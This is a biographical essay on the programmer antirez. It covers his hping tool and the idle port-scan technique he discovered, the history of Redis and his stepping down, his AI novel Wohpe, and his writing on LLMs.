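# Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez): from hping and Redis to writing about AI

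## Early security work: hping and the idle scan

Salvatore Sanfilippo, known online as antirez, is an Italian programmer and writer born in Sicily in 1977. Programmers know him mostly for Redis, a database he created in 2009 and released as open source, under a licence that let anyone read, change, redistribute and sell it. He maintained it until 2020, reviewing changes and deciding which to include. Much of his more recent writing is about large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, which can answer questions and write code. Programmers pay attention to this writing largely because so many of them have used his software or read its source. He first became known for his work in network security, a decade before Redis.

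### Milan and hping

Sanfilippo took three years of architecture courses in Palermo ("of building and cities, not computers", he writes in *Curriculum Vitae*, a 2006 page on his old blog), then dropped the degree and wrote programs instead. Around September 1998, at 21, he moved to Milan for a full-time job at Seclab, the security division of Intesis. He stayed only some months, but in *Viva Facebook!* (antirez, 2008) he counts them among the most significant in his history with computers.

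Lorenzo Cavallaro, one of Sanfilippo's colleagues at Seclab, was experimenting with raw sockets. Data travels across the Internet in short units called packets, each of which begins with a header containing the sender's address, the receiver's address and other control information. The operating system normally fills in the header, but a raw socket lets a program fill it in with any values the programmer likes, including ones no ordinary system would choose. Sanfilippo learned from Cavallaro how to send such packets and released the first version of hping within days.

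The name comes from ping, the standard command that sends a test message to another computer and prints the reply. hping does the same with packets the user designs. The help screen of version 0.66, which Sanfilippo (1998) reproduced in *about the ip header id*, lists a switch for each TCP flag (the bits that mark a packet as opening, acknowledging or resetting a connection). Other switches split a packet into two fragments, because some weak filters let fragments through, or put a false length into the header. Standards describe how a system should treat a normal packet, but operating systems differ in how they treat abnormal ones, so the reply to an odd packet can reveal what software runs at the other end or what a firewall lets past. In a retrospective he posted on his blog about 25 years later, antirez writes that he first meant the tool for exploration, sending bizarre packets around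 to see what came back.

He then led two successors, hping2 and hping3. The main new feature of hping3 was scripting, as antirez explains in *hping3 README file*. A tester could write a short program in the language Tcl to send a packet, read the answer and choose the next packet based on it, whereas earlier versions took one command at a time. The documentation page *hping3* from Kali Linux, a Linux distribution for security testers, lists testing firewalls, forging port scans, tracing routes and identifying remote operating systems among the tool's uses. The last stable release dates from November 2005, and Kali was still packaging it in December 2025. Linux Magazine's *Security testing with hping* called the tool the "de facto packet generator".

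### A counter that everybody could read

After a few minutes of playing with hping, Sanfilippo noticed that the identification numbers in the replies kept going up, which seemed odd.

That number, the IP identification field, lets the receiver work out which fragments belong together when a router has split a packet that was too big for some link on its route. The field has 16 bits, so IDs run from 0 to 65,535 and then start again. The 1981 standard required only that a sender avoid reusing an ID while an earlier packet to the same destination might still be travelling. It did not address the security of predictable IDs, as Gont and Arce (2023) recount in *Unfortunate History of Transient Numeric Identifiers*, and many systems used the easiest method, a single counter that went up by one for every packet sent to any destination.

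Anyone who gets two replies from such a machine can subtract one ID from the other to learn how many packets it sent in between. On 14 December 1998 Sanfilippo posted this observation to Bugtraq, the mailing list on which security researchers published new vulnerabilities. As a demonstration, he used hping to show that the Debian project's web server was sending roughly 40 to 60 packets a second. The harm he had in mind was modest, that a company could estimate the traffic of a competitor's site. He proposed two remedies, random IDs without repeats or a separate counter for each destination, but did not much like the second.

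Vern Paxson, a network researcher at Lawrence Berkeley, answered within a day. In *Re: about the ip header id*, Paxson (1998) wrote that people who measured the Internet had known the trick "for a while", that Solaris already kept separate counters, and that a simple shuffling algorithm would produce the random IDs. Paxson did not say whether the leak mattered. The claim that experts thought it nearly harmless comes from Sanfilippo, who recalled 25 years later that an unnamed "Internet luminary" had told him the behaviour was common knowledge, most people saw no risk in it, and fixing it would take too large an overhaul of operating systems. His account is easy to believe because several vendors were slow to act.

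Sanfilippo was sure that the counter, combined with something else, would allow a far more serious attack, and he kept raising the idea with Cavallaro before he knew what else it needed. He worked out the answer on paper first, because hping lacked a function he needed for a real test. He recalls, without much confidence, that it could not yet set the right TCP flags, but the help screen of version 0.66 lists those flags. The missing function was probably an option for forging a sender's address. The help screen doesn't list one, and the announcement four days later calls for version 0.67, which has it.

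### How the idle scan works

A port is a number that directs incoming traffic to a particular program on a machine. Web servers usually listen on port 80 and mail servers on port 25. A port is open if a program is listening on it. Finding a machine's open ports is a normal first step in auditing it or breaking into it. The simple way is to send each port a connection request and see what comes back, but the request carries a return address, which reveals who is scanning. Forging that address hides the scanner but seems to defeat the purpose, because the replies then go to another machine.

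The idle scan makes use of that somebody else. It is a way to learn which ports of a computer are open by watching a third, inactive computer, and it rests on three pieces of ordinary behaviour set out by antirez (1998), in *new tcp scan method*:

- A machine that receives a connection request (a SYN packet) answers with an acceptance (SYN/ACK) if the port is open and with a reset (RST) if it is closed.
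- A machine that receives an acceptance it never asked for answers with a reset, while a machine that receives an unexpected reset sends nothing.
- On many systems, the ID counter shows how many packets the machine has sent.

Suppose someone scanning a target wants to know whether its port 80 is open, and has found an idle machine with a predictable counter.

1. The scanner sends the idle machine an acceptance out of the blue. The idle machine answers with a reset, and that packet has ID 1000.
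2. The scanner sends the target a connection request for port 80, with the idle machine's address as the sender.
3. The scanner repeats step 1 and reads the ID of the new answer.

If port 80 is open, the target sends its acceptance to the idle machine. The idle machine never asked for a connection, so it replies with a reset, using up ID 1001. The answer to the scanner's second probe then has ID 1002. If the port is closed, the target sends the idle machine a reset, the idle machine sends nothing back, and the answer to the second probe has ID 1001. The scan cannot distinguish closed ports from filtered ones, because when a firewall silently discards the request, nothing reaches the idle machine and the answer also has ID 1001.

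The scanner has not sent the target any packets from its own address. It infers each port's state from a side effect, a method antirez likens to detecting an unseen planet by its pull on a visible one. Any alarm at the target would identify the idle machine as the source. The scan also shows which ports are open to the idle machine, which may be more than the scanner could reach directly. *TCP Idle Scan (-sI)*, a chapter of the manual for the widely used port scanner Nmap, gives the example of a company database that accepts connections only from the company's web server. An ordinary scan of the database might find every port shut, but an idle scan using the web server as the idle machine could find the database port open. The attacker would then know which machine is worth breaking into first.

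The method needs a machine that really is idle. If it sends one unrelated packet between the two probes, the ID rises by two and a closed port looks open. A machine that picks its IDs at random won't work. Neither will one that keeps a separate counter for each correspondent, because the reset it sends to the target then doesn't change the IDs the scanner sees. The forged request also has to reach the Internet, and many providers drop outgoing packets whose sender address is not one of their own. Old printers work well as idle machines because they have simple network software and send little traffic.

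The idle scan is also slow. According to Nmap's manual, a scan that ordinarily takes 15 seconds can take 15 minutes or more. To save time, Nmap sends requests to as many as 100 ports before it checks the idle machine's ID counter. The increase shows how many of those ports are open, but not which ones. Most ports are closed, so the number is usually zero and Nmap can move on. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and tests each half. In the manual's example, requests to ports 24, 25 and 110 raise the ID from 15681 to 15684, one step for the probe itself and two for open ports, and further rounds identify the open ports as 25 and 110. Before scanning, Nmap tests the candidate idle machine by sending it four packets forged to look as if they came from the target, then checks whether the counter rises to match. If it doesn't, either a provider is blocking forged packets or the machine keeps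 a separate count for each host it communicates with.

### From "dumb host scan" to Nmap

Sanfilippo dreaded writing a long technical message in English, so he and Cavallaro wrote the Bugtraq post together. It went out at 7:47 in the morning on 18 December 1998. It describes a scan involving host A ("evil host"), host B ("silent host") and host C, the victim. Sanfilippo proposed calling it the "dumb host scan", after B. The post includes hping output from two windows as evidence. The first runs `hping B -r`, which shows B's counter going up by exactly one with each probe. The second runs `hping C -a B -S`, which sends C connection requests in B's name. If the port on C is open, the counter in the first window starts to show jumps of two and three; if it is closed, the counter keeps going up by one. Sanfilippo ended by apologising for the English and promising a paper on building the method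 into a port scanner such as Nmap.

Almost a year later, a programmer using the name LiquidK had still not come across a practical implementation and wrote one to find out whether the idea worked on real networks. It did, "althought a little slow", LiquidK (1999) reported in *idlescan (ip.id portscanner)*. The tool could spread a scan over several idle machines, so that the target appeared to have many attackers. The tool's name, idlescan, replaced Sanfilippo's name for the technique.

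Fyodor, the pseudonym of Nmap's author Gordon Lyon, added the idle scan to Nmap on 9 July 2001. In *Nmap 2.54BETA26 released*, Fyodor (2001) called it the coolest feature of the new version and credited Antirez with inventing it. In a 2002 paper on the Nmap website, he wrote that he had expected immediate patches from operating system makers, many of whom had ignored the problem for years as merely "theoretical". He released a reliable public tool partly to make that position harder to defend. Researchers adapted the technique to detect whether something was blocking packets between two distant machines, and then used it to measure Internet censorship, according to Daymude, Espinoza and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy and Comparative Analysis of IPv4 Identifier Selection Correctness, Security, and Performance*.

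### What happened to the counter

Some developers began fixing predictable IDs without waiting for Nmap. The day after the announcement, awgn (1998), in *ip header id patched*, proposed a change to Linux that increased the ID by a random step instead of by one. OpenBSD, whose developers put security first, switched to random IDs the same month. Sanfilippo adapted OpenBSD's random generator for Linux in *predictable ip->id patch* (antirez, 1999), although his code fell back to a plain counter on machines with several processors. By version 2.4, the Linux developers had instead chosen to keep a separate counter for each destination and set the ID to zero in packets that routers may not split, since those packets don't need an ID.

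In 2007 a researcher named Klein managed to predict the output of the random number generators used by OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Apple's system, which made idle scans possible again. OpenBSD then switched to a continually reshuffled list of all the possible values, which is close to what Paxson had suggested in one line in December 1998. Windows kept its single counter until Windows 8, in 2012. Current Linux answers an unexpected acceptance with a reset whose ID is always zero, so the first step of the scan yields nothing. FreeBSD 14 still uses a single counter for packets that routers may split, and its random option is off by default to save processing time.

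Daymude and colleagues also compared seven ways of choosing IDs. They found that the old single counter was the fastest and most secure option for packets outside an established connection on a machine that sends a lot of traffic. The weakness Sanfilippo found affects only quiet machines, because on a busy one the other traffic hides what the scanner is looking for.

IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, had the same problem. Gont and Arce note that a revised IPv6 specification, published in December 1998, the same month as Sanfilippo's two posts, still suggested a counter for the equivalent field. In 2011 a researcher showed how to run idle scans over IPv6, but the suggestion stayed in the specification until 2017.

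Sanfilippo worked as a developer and security expert for LinuxCare Italia in 2000, wrote embedded software for Innominate in 2001, and freelanced until 2005. His CV from the following years still lists the idle scan under its own heading, "Security research". Much further down, under artificial intelligence, it mentions some experience with neural networks, including an engine he had written in C. By 2012 his reputations for security work and for Redis were so separate that Fyodor, writing to Nmap's developers that February, reported as news that the Antirez who came up with the idle scan had also written Redis.

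## Redis, from a web start-up's tool to his departure in 2020

Sanfilippo stopped freelancing when he and a friend, Fabio Pitrola, founded Merzia, a web company. In the winter of 2005/2006 they built Segnalo, a site for saving bookmarks, and OKNOtizie, a social news site. Sanfilippo writes in his CV that the two sites led to a deal with Matrix, which Telecom Italia controlled. Telecom Italia eventually bought both sites, according to Brachiosoft's *Redis and its creator antirez*, a biographical essay revised after antirez pointed out errors.

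Merzia launched its next product, LLOOGG, in 2007. It showed bloggers in real time where each visitor came from, which page they were reading and where they went next. Google Analytics had no live view until 2011. Most people used LLOOGG for free, and Merzia hoped some would pay for extras. Serving a free user therefore had to cost almost nothing, but the database made that difficult.

### Why MySQL could not keep up

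Every site that used LLOOGG ran a small JavaScript program that reported each page view to Merzia's server. The server had to keep the latest views for each site and show them to the site's owner as they came in. Sanfilippo writes in his foreword to *Redis in Action*, a handbook for programmers, that a few thousand page views arrived every second at peak times and that he could afford only a small virtual machine.

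LLOOGG kept its data in MySQL, a relational database, which stores data as rows in tables on disk. To record a page view, such a database adds a row and updates any indexes on the table. To show a site's latest views, it has to find the site's rows and sort them by time. Something also has to delete the old rows, or the table keeps growing. A relational database keeps some data in memory to use the disk less, but it still has to write every change to disk eventually, and the disks of the time were slow at jumping between scattered locations. Sanfilippo felt that keeping a short list of recent items should be easier.

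He wrote a throwaway prototype that kept its lists in memory. Willison writes in *lmdb.tcl* that it was a 319-line script in Tcl, the language Sanfilippo had already built into hping3. The idea worked, so he rewrote the program in C, added a way to save the data to disk, and called it Redis. He soon made it open source, and in February 2009 a friend, David Welton, posted a link on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Brachiosoft recounts that four other people replied, and three said that similar projects already existed. The fourth, Ezra Zygmuntowicz, offered to help and wrote the library that made Redis popular among Ruby programmers.

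LLOOGG moved from MySQL to Redis only on 19 June 2009. In about nine days, the new database server handled 49 million commands and used about 35 minutes of processor time.

Some accounts give Sanfilippo a long database career before Redis. According to ITPUB's *How Redis's Founder Defied Database Rules to Build the World's Top In‑Memory Store*, he worked on Oracle and SQL Server for ten years and quit his job in 2009 to write Redis, yet the article also attributes his success to a lack of database experience. His CV contradicts the Oracle story. It lists system administration, security, embedded software, freelancing and Merzia, and the database skills it mentions are SQL, MySQL and two small embedded databases. He also had no job to quit in early 2009, since he was running his own company.

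### How Redis works

Redis is an in-memory database, which means it keeps its working data in main memory instead of on disk. Programs send it short commands over a network. Most commands name a key, which is a label the programmer chooses to identify a value.

Other databases already worked with keys and values, but in the simplest ones a value is only a string of bytes. A program that wants to add one item to a stored list has to fetch the whole list, change it and send it back, and if two programs do this at once, one may overwrite the other's change. Redis knows that the value is a list and adds the item itself. The prototype had only strings and lists, and Sanfilippo added the other main types by September 2010:

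- A list holds items in order, and a program can add or remove them at either end.
- A set holds items without order or duplicates, such as the IDs of everyone who voted for a news story. Redis can also compare sets, for example to find the articles that carry two tags at once.
- A hash holds named fields, like a record with a name and an age.
- A sorted set gives each item a score and keeps the items in order of score, which suits a table of the best players in a game.

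Redis commands are designed with their running time in mind. Adding an item to the end of a list takes as long for a list of ten items as for a list of a million. A programmer who knows the commands can predict how a program will perform, which is much harder with SQL because the database determines how to carry out a query.

Suppose the owner of site number 42 wants to keep its last 100 page views.

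1. When someone opens a page, the program sends `LPUSH visits:42 "/about, from Germany"`. Redis puts the new view at the head of the list.
2. The program sends `LTRIM visits:42 0 99`. Redis keeps positions 0 to 99 and discards everything after them.
3. When the owner looks at the live display, the program sends `LRANGE visits:42 0 9` and gets the ten newest views, newest first.

Once the list is full, every push makes it 101 items long and every trim drops the oldest one, so Redis never has to search or sort. *Design patterns*, a page on Sanfilippo's website, describes this method and a variant that trims less often. `LPUSH` returns the new length of the list, so a program that keeps 500 items can let the list reach 510 before trimming it, and send a tenth as many trim commands.

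LLOOGG worked in much the same way. The foreword to *Redis in Action* describes the same service without naming it: a JavaScript tracker, a live display and the latest page views for every site. Sanfilippo writes there that he needed "a capped list of values" with fast operations at both ends. After the switch in June 2009, he reported that LLOOGG's main data was stored in Redis lists. He doesn't say which command kept the lists short, and either trimming them or removing the oldest item from the far end would have worked. Twitter later used Redis for a similar job. Sanfilippo told Pivotal in 2013 that Twitter used it to keep the latest few hundred tweets ready for every active user.

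Main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so Redis also saves copies to disk. It does this with `fork`, a Unix function that splits a running program into two identical processes. The new process writes all the data to a temporary file, renames the file to replace the previous copy, and exits, while the original process keeps answering commands. The two share memory at first, and the operating system duplicates a piece of it only when one of them changes it. The file therefore shows the data as they stood at a single moment, and saving doesn't normally need twice the memory.

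However, a crash destroys any data that arrived after the last copy. For LLOOGG, losing a few minutes of page views hardly mattered. Redis later gained a log of changes that reduces the loss, but Sanfilippo still told VentureBeat in 2016 that he wouldn't recommend Redis for a payment system. All the data must also fit in memory, where a list or set can take ten times as much space as on disk, according to Redis' early *FAQ*.

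Sanfilippo concluded from his trouble with MySQL that the relational way of organising data was itself the problem. In *MongoDB and Redis*, antirez (2009) contrasted this with the thinking behind MongoDB, another new database, which kept records with named fields and allowed complex queries on them. As he understood it, MongoDB's developers thought relational databases were too bloated but organised data in roughly the right way. One reader replied that he was blaming relational theory for the faults of SQL products. Another pointed out that Redis had no easy way to look things up by value. Sanfilippo agreed that programmers had to build such lookups by hand, but said that they got no surprises in return. LLOOGG is good evidence that lists suit some jobs far better than tables, but it hardly shows that tables are wrong in general. The early FAQ even suggested using Redis and MySQL together,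 with the busy data in Redis and the bulky data in MySQL.

### "Code is like a poem"

By 2011 Sanfilippo was getting many feature requests and often didn't know how to explain his refusals, because they came down to taste. So he described his taste in the seven points of the *Redis Manifesto* (antirez, 2011), which he published on 1 March and planned to ship with the software.

Several of the manifesto's points concern simplicity. Every feature adds code, and a small feature isn't worth thousands of lines. Redis should also not hide difficulties from its users, such as the trade-offs in an operation that cannot work well across several machines. A later version, quoted on blog.8-p.info, adds the political argument that users can't freely change code they can't understand, whatever the licence allows. Redis should therefore stay small enough for one programmer to learn in detail by reading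 the source for a couple of weeks.

The fourth point, which begins "Code is like a poem", is about borrowing other people's code. Sanfilippo compares adding an outside library to Redis with ending a Shakespeare play with Dante's *Paradiso*, but he was happy to use libraries that were beautiful and self-contained. Some readers loved this point, one found it childish, and another worried that such a vague standard would put off contributors. That worry was reasonable, because contributors couldn't test for beauty as they could for correctness and had to rely on Sanfilippo's judgment.

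The manifesto's last point is that writing Redis should be a joy, and that once the joy has gone, "the best thing to do is stop".

Keeping Redis simple meant saying no all day, as Sanfilippo put it to VentureBeat. Once he tried saying yes more often for about three months, and the code became less stable. He could spend weeks thinking about a change without writing any code, and suspected that people who saw no activity thought he was out drinking wine. For years he also resisted modules, add-ons that let other people give Redis new commands, because he feared that programmers who used Redis would no longer share a vocabulary. Someone eventually made a separate version of Redis with modules. Few users switched to it, but it led Sanfilippo to add modules himself. He could have built a basic module system in about a week, but he spent months on one that let him keep changing the core of Redis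 without breaking anybody's modules.

He has admitted that he wasn't consistent about this. He turned down some features that seemed to fit perfectly, yet added an entire interpreter for the Lua programming language to Redis when the idea "looked like nuts".

### Who paid for it

For about a year nobody paid Sanfilippo to work on Redis, and his companies covered his bills. He didn't want to be a consultant, because he would have spent his time adapting Redis to each customer's needs. He planned to sell Redis Tools, a set of programs for inspecting and monitoring a Redis database, and considered giving paying customers new code six months before everyone else. Then companies began offering to hire him. He chose VMware, which makes software for running virtual machines, partly because its engineers had first contacted him to talk about the internals of Redis. In *VMware* (antirez, 2010), he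 announced on 15 March that he would work on Redis full time from Sicily, that Redis would stay open source, and that VMware had suggested making Redis Tools open source too.

In May 2013 his job moved to Pivotal, which had split off from VMware. His last move was to Redis Labs, a Tel Aviv company that ran Redis for paying customers. He moved in June 2015 according to the Redis project's list of sponsors, but the company announced it on 15 July.

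In the post about the move, antirez explains that Redis Labs had developers working on the core and could see how Redis behaved in thousands of real installations. He had never wanted his own Redis company, because he wanted time for his family and wanted Redis to remain a plain open source project. A year later, he told VentureBeat more bluntly that Redis had grown to nearly the limit of what one person could handle, and that Redis Labs had hired programmers who understood all of it, so the project could survive if a truck hit him. He had also stopped believing that large open source projects could last without funding. One wrong line in systems software can break everything, and he found that good contributions rarely came from unpaid programmers.

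Sanfilippo released Redis under the BSD licence, which made it harder to earn money from the project because anyone could sell the software without giving anything back. In the same interview, he complained that cloud companies such as Amazon could take most of the value out of a project this way, which he called "the AWS problem". The company changed the licence in 2024 and again in 2025, years after he had stepped down.

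In 2024 he called himself "a freaking Robin Hood of open source software", explaining that companies had paid him well to serve the people who used Redis rather than the companies themselves. *Welcome back to Redis, antirez* (Trollope and Sanfilippo, 2024) republished the post on the company's blog when he rejoined, so the setting was not neutral. Much of the record supports him. Redis remained free under all three employers, and VMware and Redis Labs paid other people to work on it too. But the companies also benefited. When Redis Labs (2015) announced his arrival, it already had more than 5,000 paying customers for a product built on his free one. The employers also had some influence on his work. He told VentureBeat that before the move there had been more emphasis on the internals of Redis, while Redis Labs encouraged him to work on features that users would notice.

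### Why he left

In May 2019 Sanfilippo published a long post about the strain of maintaining open source software. He was replying to another maintainer who was worn down after years on his own project and had asked for advice. He began with what he called the flood effect. As Redis grew popular, messages, bug reports and proposed changes increased much faster than the number of people qualified to judge them. He disliked the usual remedy of closing old reports automatically, because he thought it only made a project look tidy. So he ignored a great many people and felt terrible about it.

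The flood also changed his job from designing software, which he had become known for, to mostly reading other people's code. He thought he could have written much of it better, since contributors tended to solve their own immediate problem while he had the whole of Redis in mind. Sometimes he ignored the queue for weeks to design something, but he felt increasingly guilty.

He found the regular hours hard as well. Before Redis he had never worked every weekday. He might work for a week and then stop for two, and he wrote Redis this way during its first two years, when it developed fastest. Once companies were paying him, he felt obliged to keep a normal schedule, and he believed he got less done as a result. He was also used to changing projects every six months. For a while he coped by treating parts of Redis as separate projects, but he always had to return to the same list of problems.

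Other complaints in the post were more personal. He was afraid of losing the technical leadership of Redis because many users wanted something bigger and faster-moving than he did. He found the rude minority exhausting. He sometimes thought the work was futile, because even a great program gets replaced by a better one, while a book can last for centuries. He added that the job had also given him a lot of joy, and that he had chosen to write about the bad side.

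He told Zicari (2019), in *On Redis. Interview with Salvatore Sanfilippo*, that by November 2019 several people were contributing every day and the project was no longer "mostly myself". The extra help made it easier to leave, but didn't give him back the job he had liked, because somebody still had to coordinate the contributors.

He stepped down on 30 June 2020, soon after the release of Redis 6. In his farewell post, he wrote that most of his attention now went to checking what other developers told him about the code, and that "I never wanted to be a software maintainer". He said he wrote code to express himself, that its usefulness was a side effect, and that he "would rather be remembered as a bad artist than a good programmer". He accepted that Redis now needed a maintainer more than an artist. His employers gave a slightly different reason. Bengal and Shoolman (2020) wrote in *Thank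 You, Salvatore Sanfilippo* that overseeing such a large project alone for over a decade was a huge task. Sanfilippo minded the kind of work more than the amount, although his 2019 post shows how one led to the other.

He asked two colleagues at Redis Labs, Yossi Gottlieb and Oran Agra, to take over. They had helped him most in recent years and had tried to understand his ideas even when he was hard to follow. He let them decide how to run the project, because designing a new way to maintain it was part of the work he wanted to escape. They set up a core team that included members from outside the company. Madelyn Olson, one of its members, recalls in Intel's *When You Have to Fork a Project* that five people took over work that one person had done.

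Sanfilippo kept a seat on Redis Labs' advisory board, where he was to suggest new features. Otherwise he had no firm plans. He thought he might write more blog posts and make more videos explaining technology to the Italian public, and he doubted he would give up programming. By his own account, he didn't look at the Redis source code again for almost four and a half years.

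## A novel about AI, a first essay on LLMs and the return to Redis

Sanfilippo's interest in neural networks long predates LLMs. He recalls writing his first neural network library in 2003 and being "totally shocked" by how powerful the idea was. That library is probably the C engine mentioned in his CV.

### Neural networks as a hobby

Another programmer's copy of the code, *nn.h* (antirez, 2016), has a copyright notice that runs from 2003 to 2016. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To train the network, the program compares the network's output with the right answer and calculates whether raising each weight would increase or reduce the error.

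Sanfilippo's library used a training method called resilient backpropagation, which uses only that direction and ignores how strong the effect is. Each weight has its own step size, which grows when the direction is the same as in the previous round. If the direction has flipped, the weight has probably overshot, so the program undoes the last step and makes the next one smaller. The library could also print a trained network as a Tcl procedure.

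In 2016 he brought the same method into Redis with an add-on called neural-redis. It made a neural network a type of value, like a list or a set, so a program could collect examples and train the network inside the database. The network could predict numbers or sort items into classes, according to SourcePulse's *neural-redis*. The add-on existed by 2 October of that year, when another developer started the client library described in Ecosyste.ms' *Neurolog*. The library's documentation gives the example of a network called "additions" that takes two numbers as input.

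He later learned Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, by working through its documentation. He experimented with it for at least a year, then switched to a rival library, PyTorch. By then ChatGPT existed, and antirez writes that he let it write the PyTorch code while he designed the network.

### *Wohpe*

In May 2021 antirez said he had paused programming a year earlier to write a novel. He had expected writing fiction to be completely different from programming but found it similar, since a program and a novel both need good individual lines and a sound overall structure. The main difference he saw was that programmers count on fixing their first version later, while a novelist has "a single bullet". He thought programmers should write the first core of a new system as if they, too, had only one chance. He hoped to finish the book within a month or two of getting his editor's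 notes. It reached Italian bookshops in July 2022.

*Wohpe* opens with Nathan Frei, an engineer who has spent his career on self-driving cars, complaining that a neural network with ten to the sixteenth parameters is "going to end up in a stupid car". That is more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, the best-known language model while Sanfilippo was writing. The car goes rogue and seems to want its freedom, and the world bans strong AI. Twenty years later, climate change is out of control, and people suspend the ban to build Wohpe, a large network that may save them. The publisher's description on Apple Books (*Wohpe*, 2022) adds that it may also be "the end of everything".

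The fullest review is Loris Cro's *The First English Review of Wohpe* (2022), which is based on the Italian text. Cro liked the fast pace and the way small details build up the setting, such as a lift that remembers where each passenger usually gets off. He found the book "almost weirdly" optimistic about technology for a story about a world near collapse, because its machines serve people's comfort and waste little. He doubted that the rogue car was plausible, since he thought a network trained to drive would have no reason to develop an animal's urge to survive, which humans get from their genes. He added that he was no AI expert.

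In *Leggendo Wohpe*, Vicki Boykis highlighted the debate about whether AI is conscious and the question of how people's actions now will affect their children. She admired the book, but she had helped revise its English translation. Jonathan Corbet, a Linux kernel developer who reads Italian science fiction to practise the language, enjoyed it and thought the author "actually had a clue" about how language models work. He is the most independent of the three because he learned only afterwards that the novelist had created Redis.

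None of them mentions basic income or automated work, but Sanfilippo himself wrote in January 2026 that he had left his job in 2020 to write a novel about AI, universal basic income and a society adapting to the automation of work. His farewell post didn't mention a novel, although he must have started the book at about that time.

He now also describes the novel as a forecast. In *Control the ideas, not the code*, antirez (2026) says that it announced "many things that now happened" before ChatGPT existed, along with others he still expects. The Italian edition did come out before ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November 2022. The English edition came out after ChatGPT. Apple Books dates it to 13 December, and Boykis remembers reading the translation in the last weeks of the year, before she and Sanfilippo revised it.

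The forecast is harder to check because he doesn't say which things he means. The events described in the reviews (a runaway car, a worldwide ban on strong AI, a ban lifted to save the climate) have not happened. He also assumes in the book that networks become more intelligent as they grow, which has held up well, but plenty of AI researchers already believed it in 2022. The automation of work would be the best candidate, but he admitted in January 2026 that he had expected programming to take at least a few more years to change so completely. The novel is good evidence that he took neural networks seriously before most programmers did, but much weaker evidence that he could predict what they would do.

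Few people read the novel, as he had expected. antirez said in 2022 that an Italian science fiction novel from a small or medium publisher does well if it sells 500 copies, and that the stupidest program he ever wrote had ten times as many users. He wasn't sure whether to write more fiction, go back to code or do both.

### "Stupid savants"

On 2 January 2024 antirez published *LLMs and Programming in the first days of 2024*, about what the models did for him. He wrote it in Italian and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, translate it. A week later he reported that he was shocked to hear his own voice in the translation. Writing in Italian and translating had taken about as long as writing in his limited English, and the result read much better, but he worried that such tools would make people too lazy to learn a language.

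In the essay, antirez wrote that LLMs are like "stupid savants who know a lot of things". He thought they reasoned poorly and would make terrible programming partners. But he saw them as useful to anyone who could check their answers, because they had the vast knowledge of libraries and conventions that modern programming demands, most of which he considered junk.

Most of his successes were of this sort. GPT-4 took thirty seconds to write a Python script that plotted the training curves of his neural networks. Another script, which grouped holiday-rental bookings by month and calculated average prices, ran correctly the first time. ChatGPT also helped him write a Bluetooth program in Objective-C, a language he hadn't used for ten years. He says he could have written it alone but wouldn't have tried, because it wouldn't have been worth the effort.

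C was different. He asked GPT-4 for a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that can show that an item is either certainly absent or probably present. The filter is a row of bits, all zero at first. To add an item, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look an item up, it checks whether all the item's bits are set. Other items may have set them by chance, which produces a false positive.

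Sanfilippo wanted a Bloom filter that could hold 100,000 strings with at most 5% false positives. GPT-4 correctly calculated the number of bits, about 620,000, and included a formula that gives four hash functions. But it wrote only two, with a comment to add more if needed. By the standard formula, two perfect hash functions with that many bits would give about 7.5% false positives, so the filter missed the target. Sanfilippo himself criticized the design, saying a good programmer would have written one function that produces as many independent positions as needed. GPT-4 supplied something closer to that only when he asked.

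GPT-4 did no better on a real job, when Sanfilippo was writing a library to read a file format for LLMs. The format stores each parameter in 6 bits, with four of the bits in one place and two in another. Even when given the code that unpacked them, GPT-4 could not explain the layout, so he worked it out with pen and paper. He concluded that for an experienced systems programmer LLMs "almost never provide acceptable solutions", but bet that a model would manage this task within months. By January 2026 he had reversed his view, calling systems programming "particularly apt" for LLMs.

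The essay records one programmer's experience without measurements, and its Bloom filter example came from a single request. Its general argument has held up better than its verdict on C. Sanfilippo accepted that LLMs learn by predicting the next piece of text, but argued that doing this well forces them to build some abstract model of what the text is about, even if that model is "weak, patchy, and imperfect". He thought critics who called LLMs parrots had ignored what anyone could see by using them. He also warned programmers that much of their work repeated the same things in slightly different forms, and that such work might not be a good job to have in five or ten years.

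He was also studying how LLMs work, and on 12 January 2024 he proposed a different way to choose the next token (a word or part of a word). An LLM gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one. The usual method, top-p, collects the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total, then picks one of them at random, favouring the likelier ones. Suppose the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01 and the chosen total is 0.4. The first two add up to only 0.39, so top-p also includes the third, which then has about a 3% chance of being picked. Antirez's method compares each token with the most likely one. If the program drops any token less than half as likely as the top one, it keeps the second and drops the third. He had spent only a couple of days on the idea and said it had had no scientific scrutiny.

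### Back to a divided project

In March 2024 Redis Labs, by then called Redis, stopped releasing new versions under the BSD licence. Users had to choose between two licences that restricted selling Redis as a service, as the cloud companies Sanfilippo had complained about in 2016 did. One, the SSPL, allows such a service only if the seller publishes all the software that runs it. Within days several long-standing contributors, including Madelyn Olson of the core team, started a fork, a separate project built from a copy of the code. They called it Valkey, kept the BSD licence, and had the support of the Linux Foundation, Amazon and Google.

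Sanfilippo watched this from outside. When he announced his return to Redis on 10 December 2024, he explained that he had been coding for fun between writing sessions and felt that he lacked a purpose. The split in the community worried him, and with his daughter growing up he thought he could manage a part-time job. After a video call with the chief executive, Rowan Trollope, he emailed to ask whether he could come back "in some kind of capacity". They agreed that he would be an evangelist, a title he didn't love, and act as a bridge between the company and its users. He would also write demonstrations and documentation and suggest new designs.

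He expected people to suspect a hidden deal, so he explained that he had approached the company himself, would get a normal salary, and held stock options, as he had before. The disclosure is useful because the same post defends the company's licence, and he stood to gain if the company did well.

Sanfilippo said the licence change had not been his decision and that he might have chosen another licence. But he had never thought that all software must be open source, and he feared that cloud companies had left new database projects without a way to make money. Most people could use Redis as before. He also saw a benefit for users, because the new licence removed the company's reason to neglect the core. Under the BSD licence, competitors could sell the core, so the company had an incentive to put its new work into modules instead.

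Sanfilippo didn't think the split was mainly about licensing. That is hard to reconcile with Valkey appearing within days of the license change, though resentment over the neglected core may have built up earlier.

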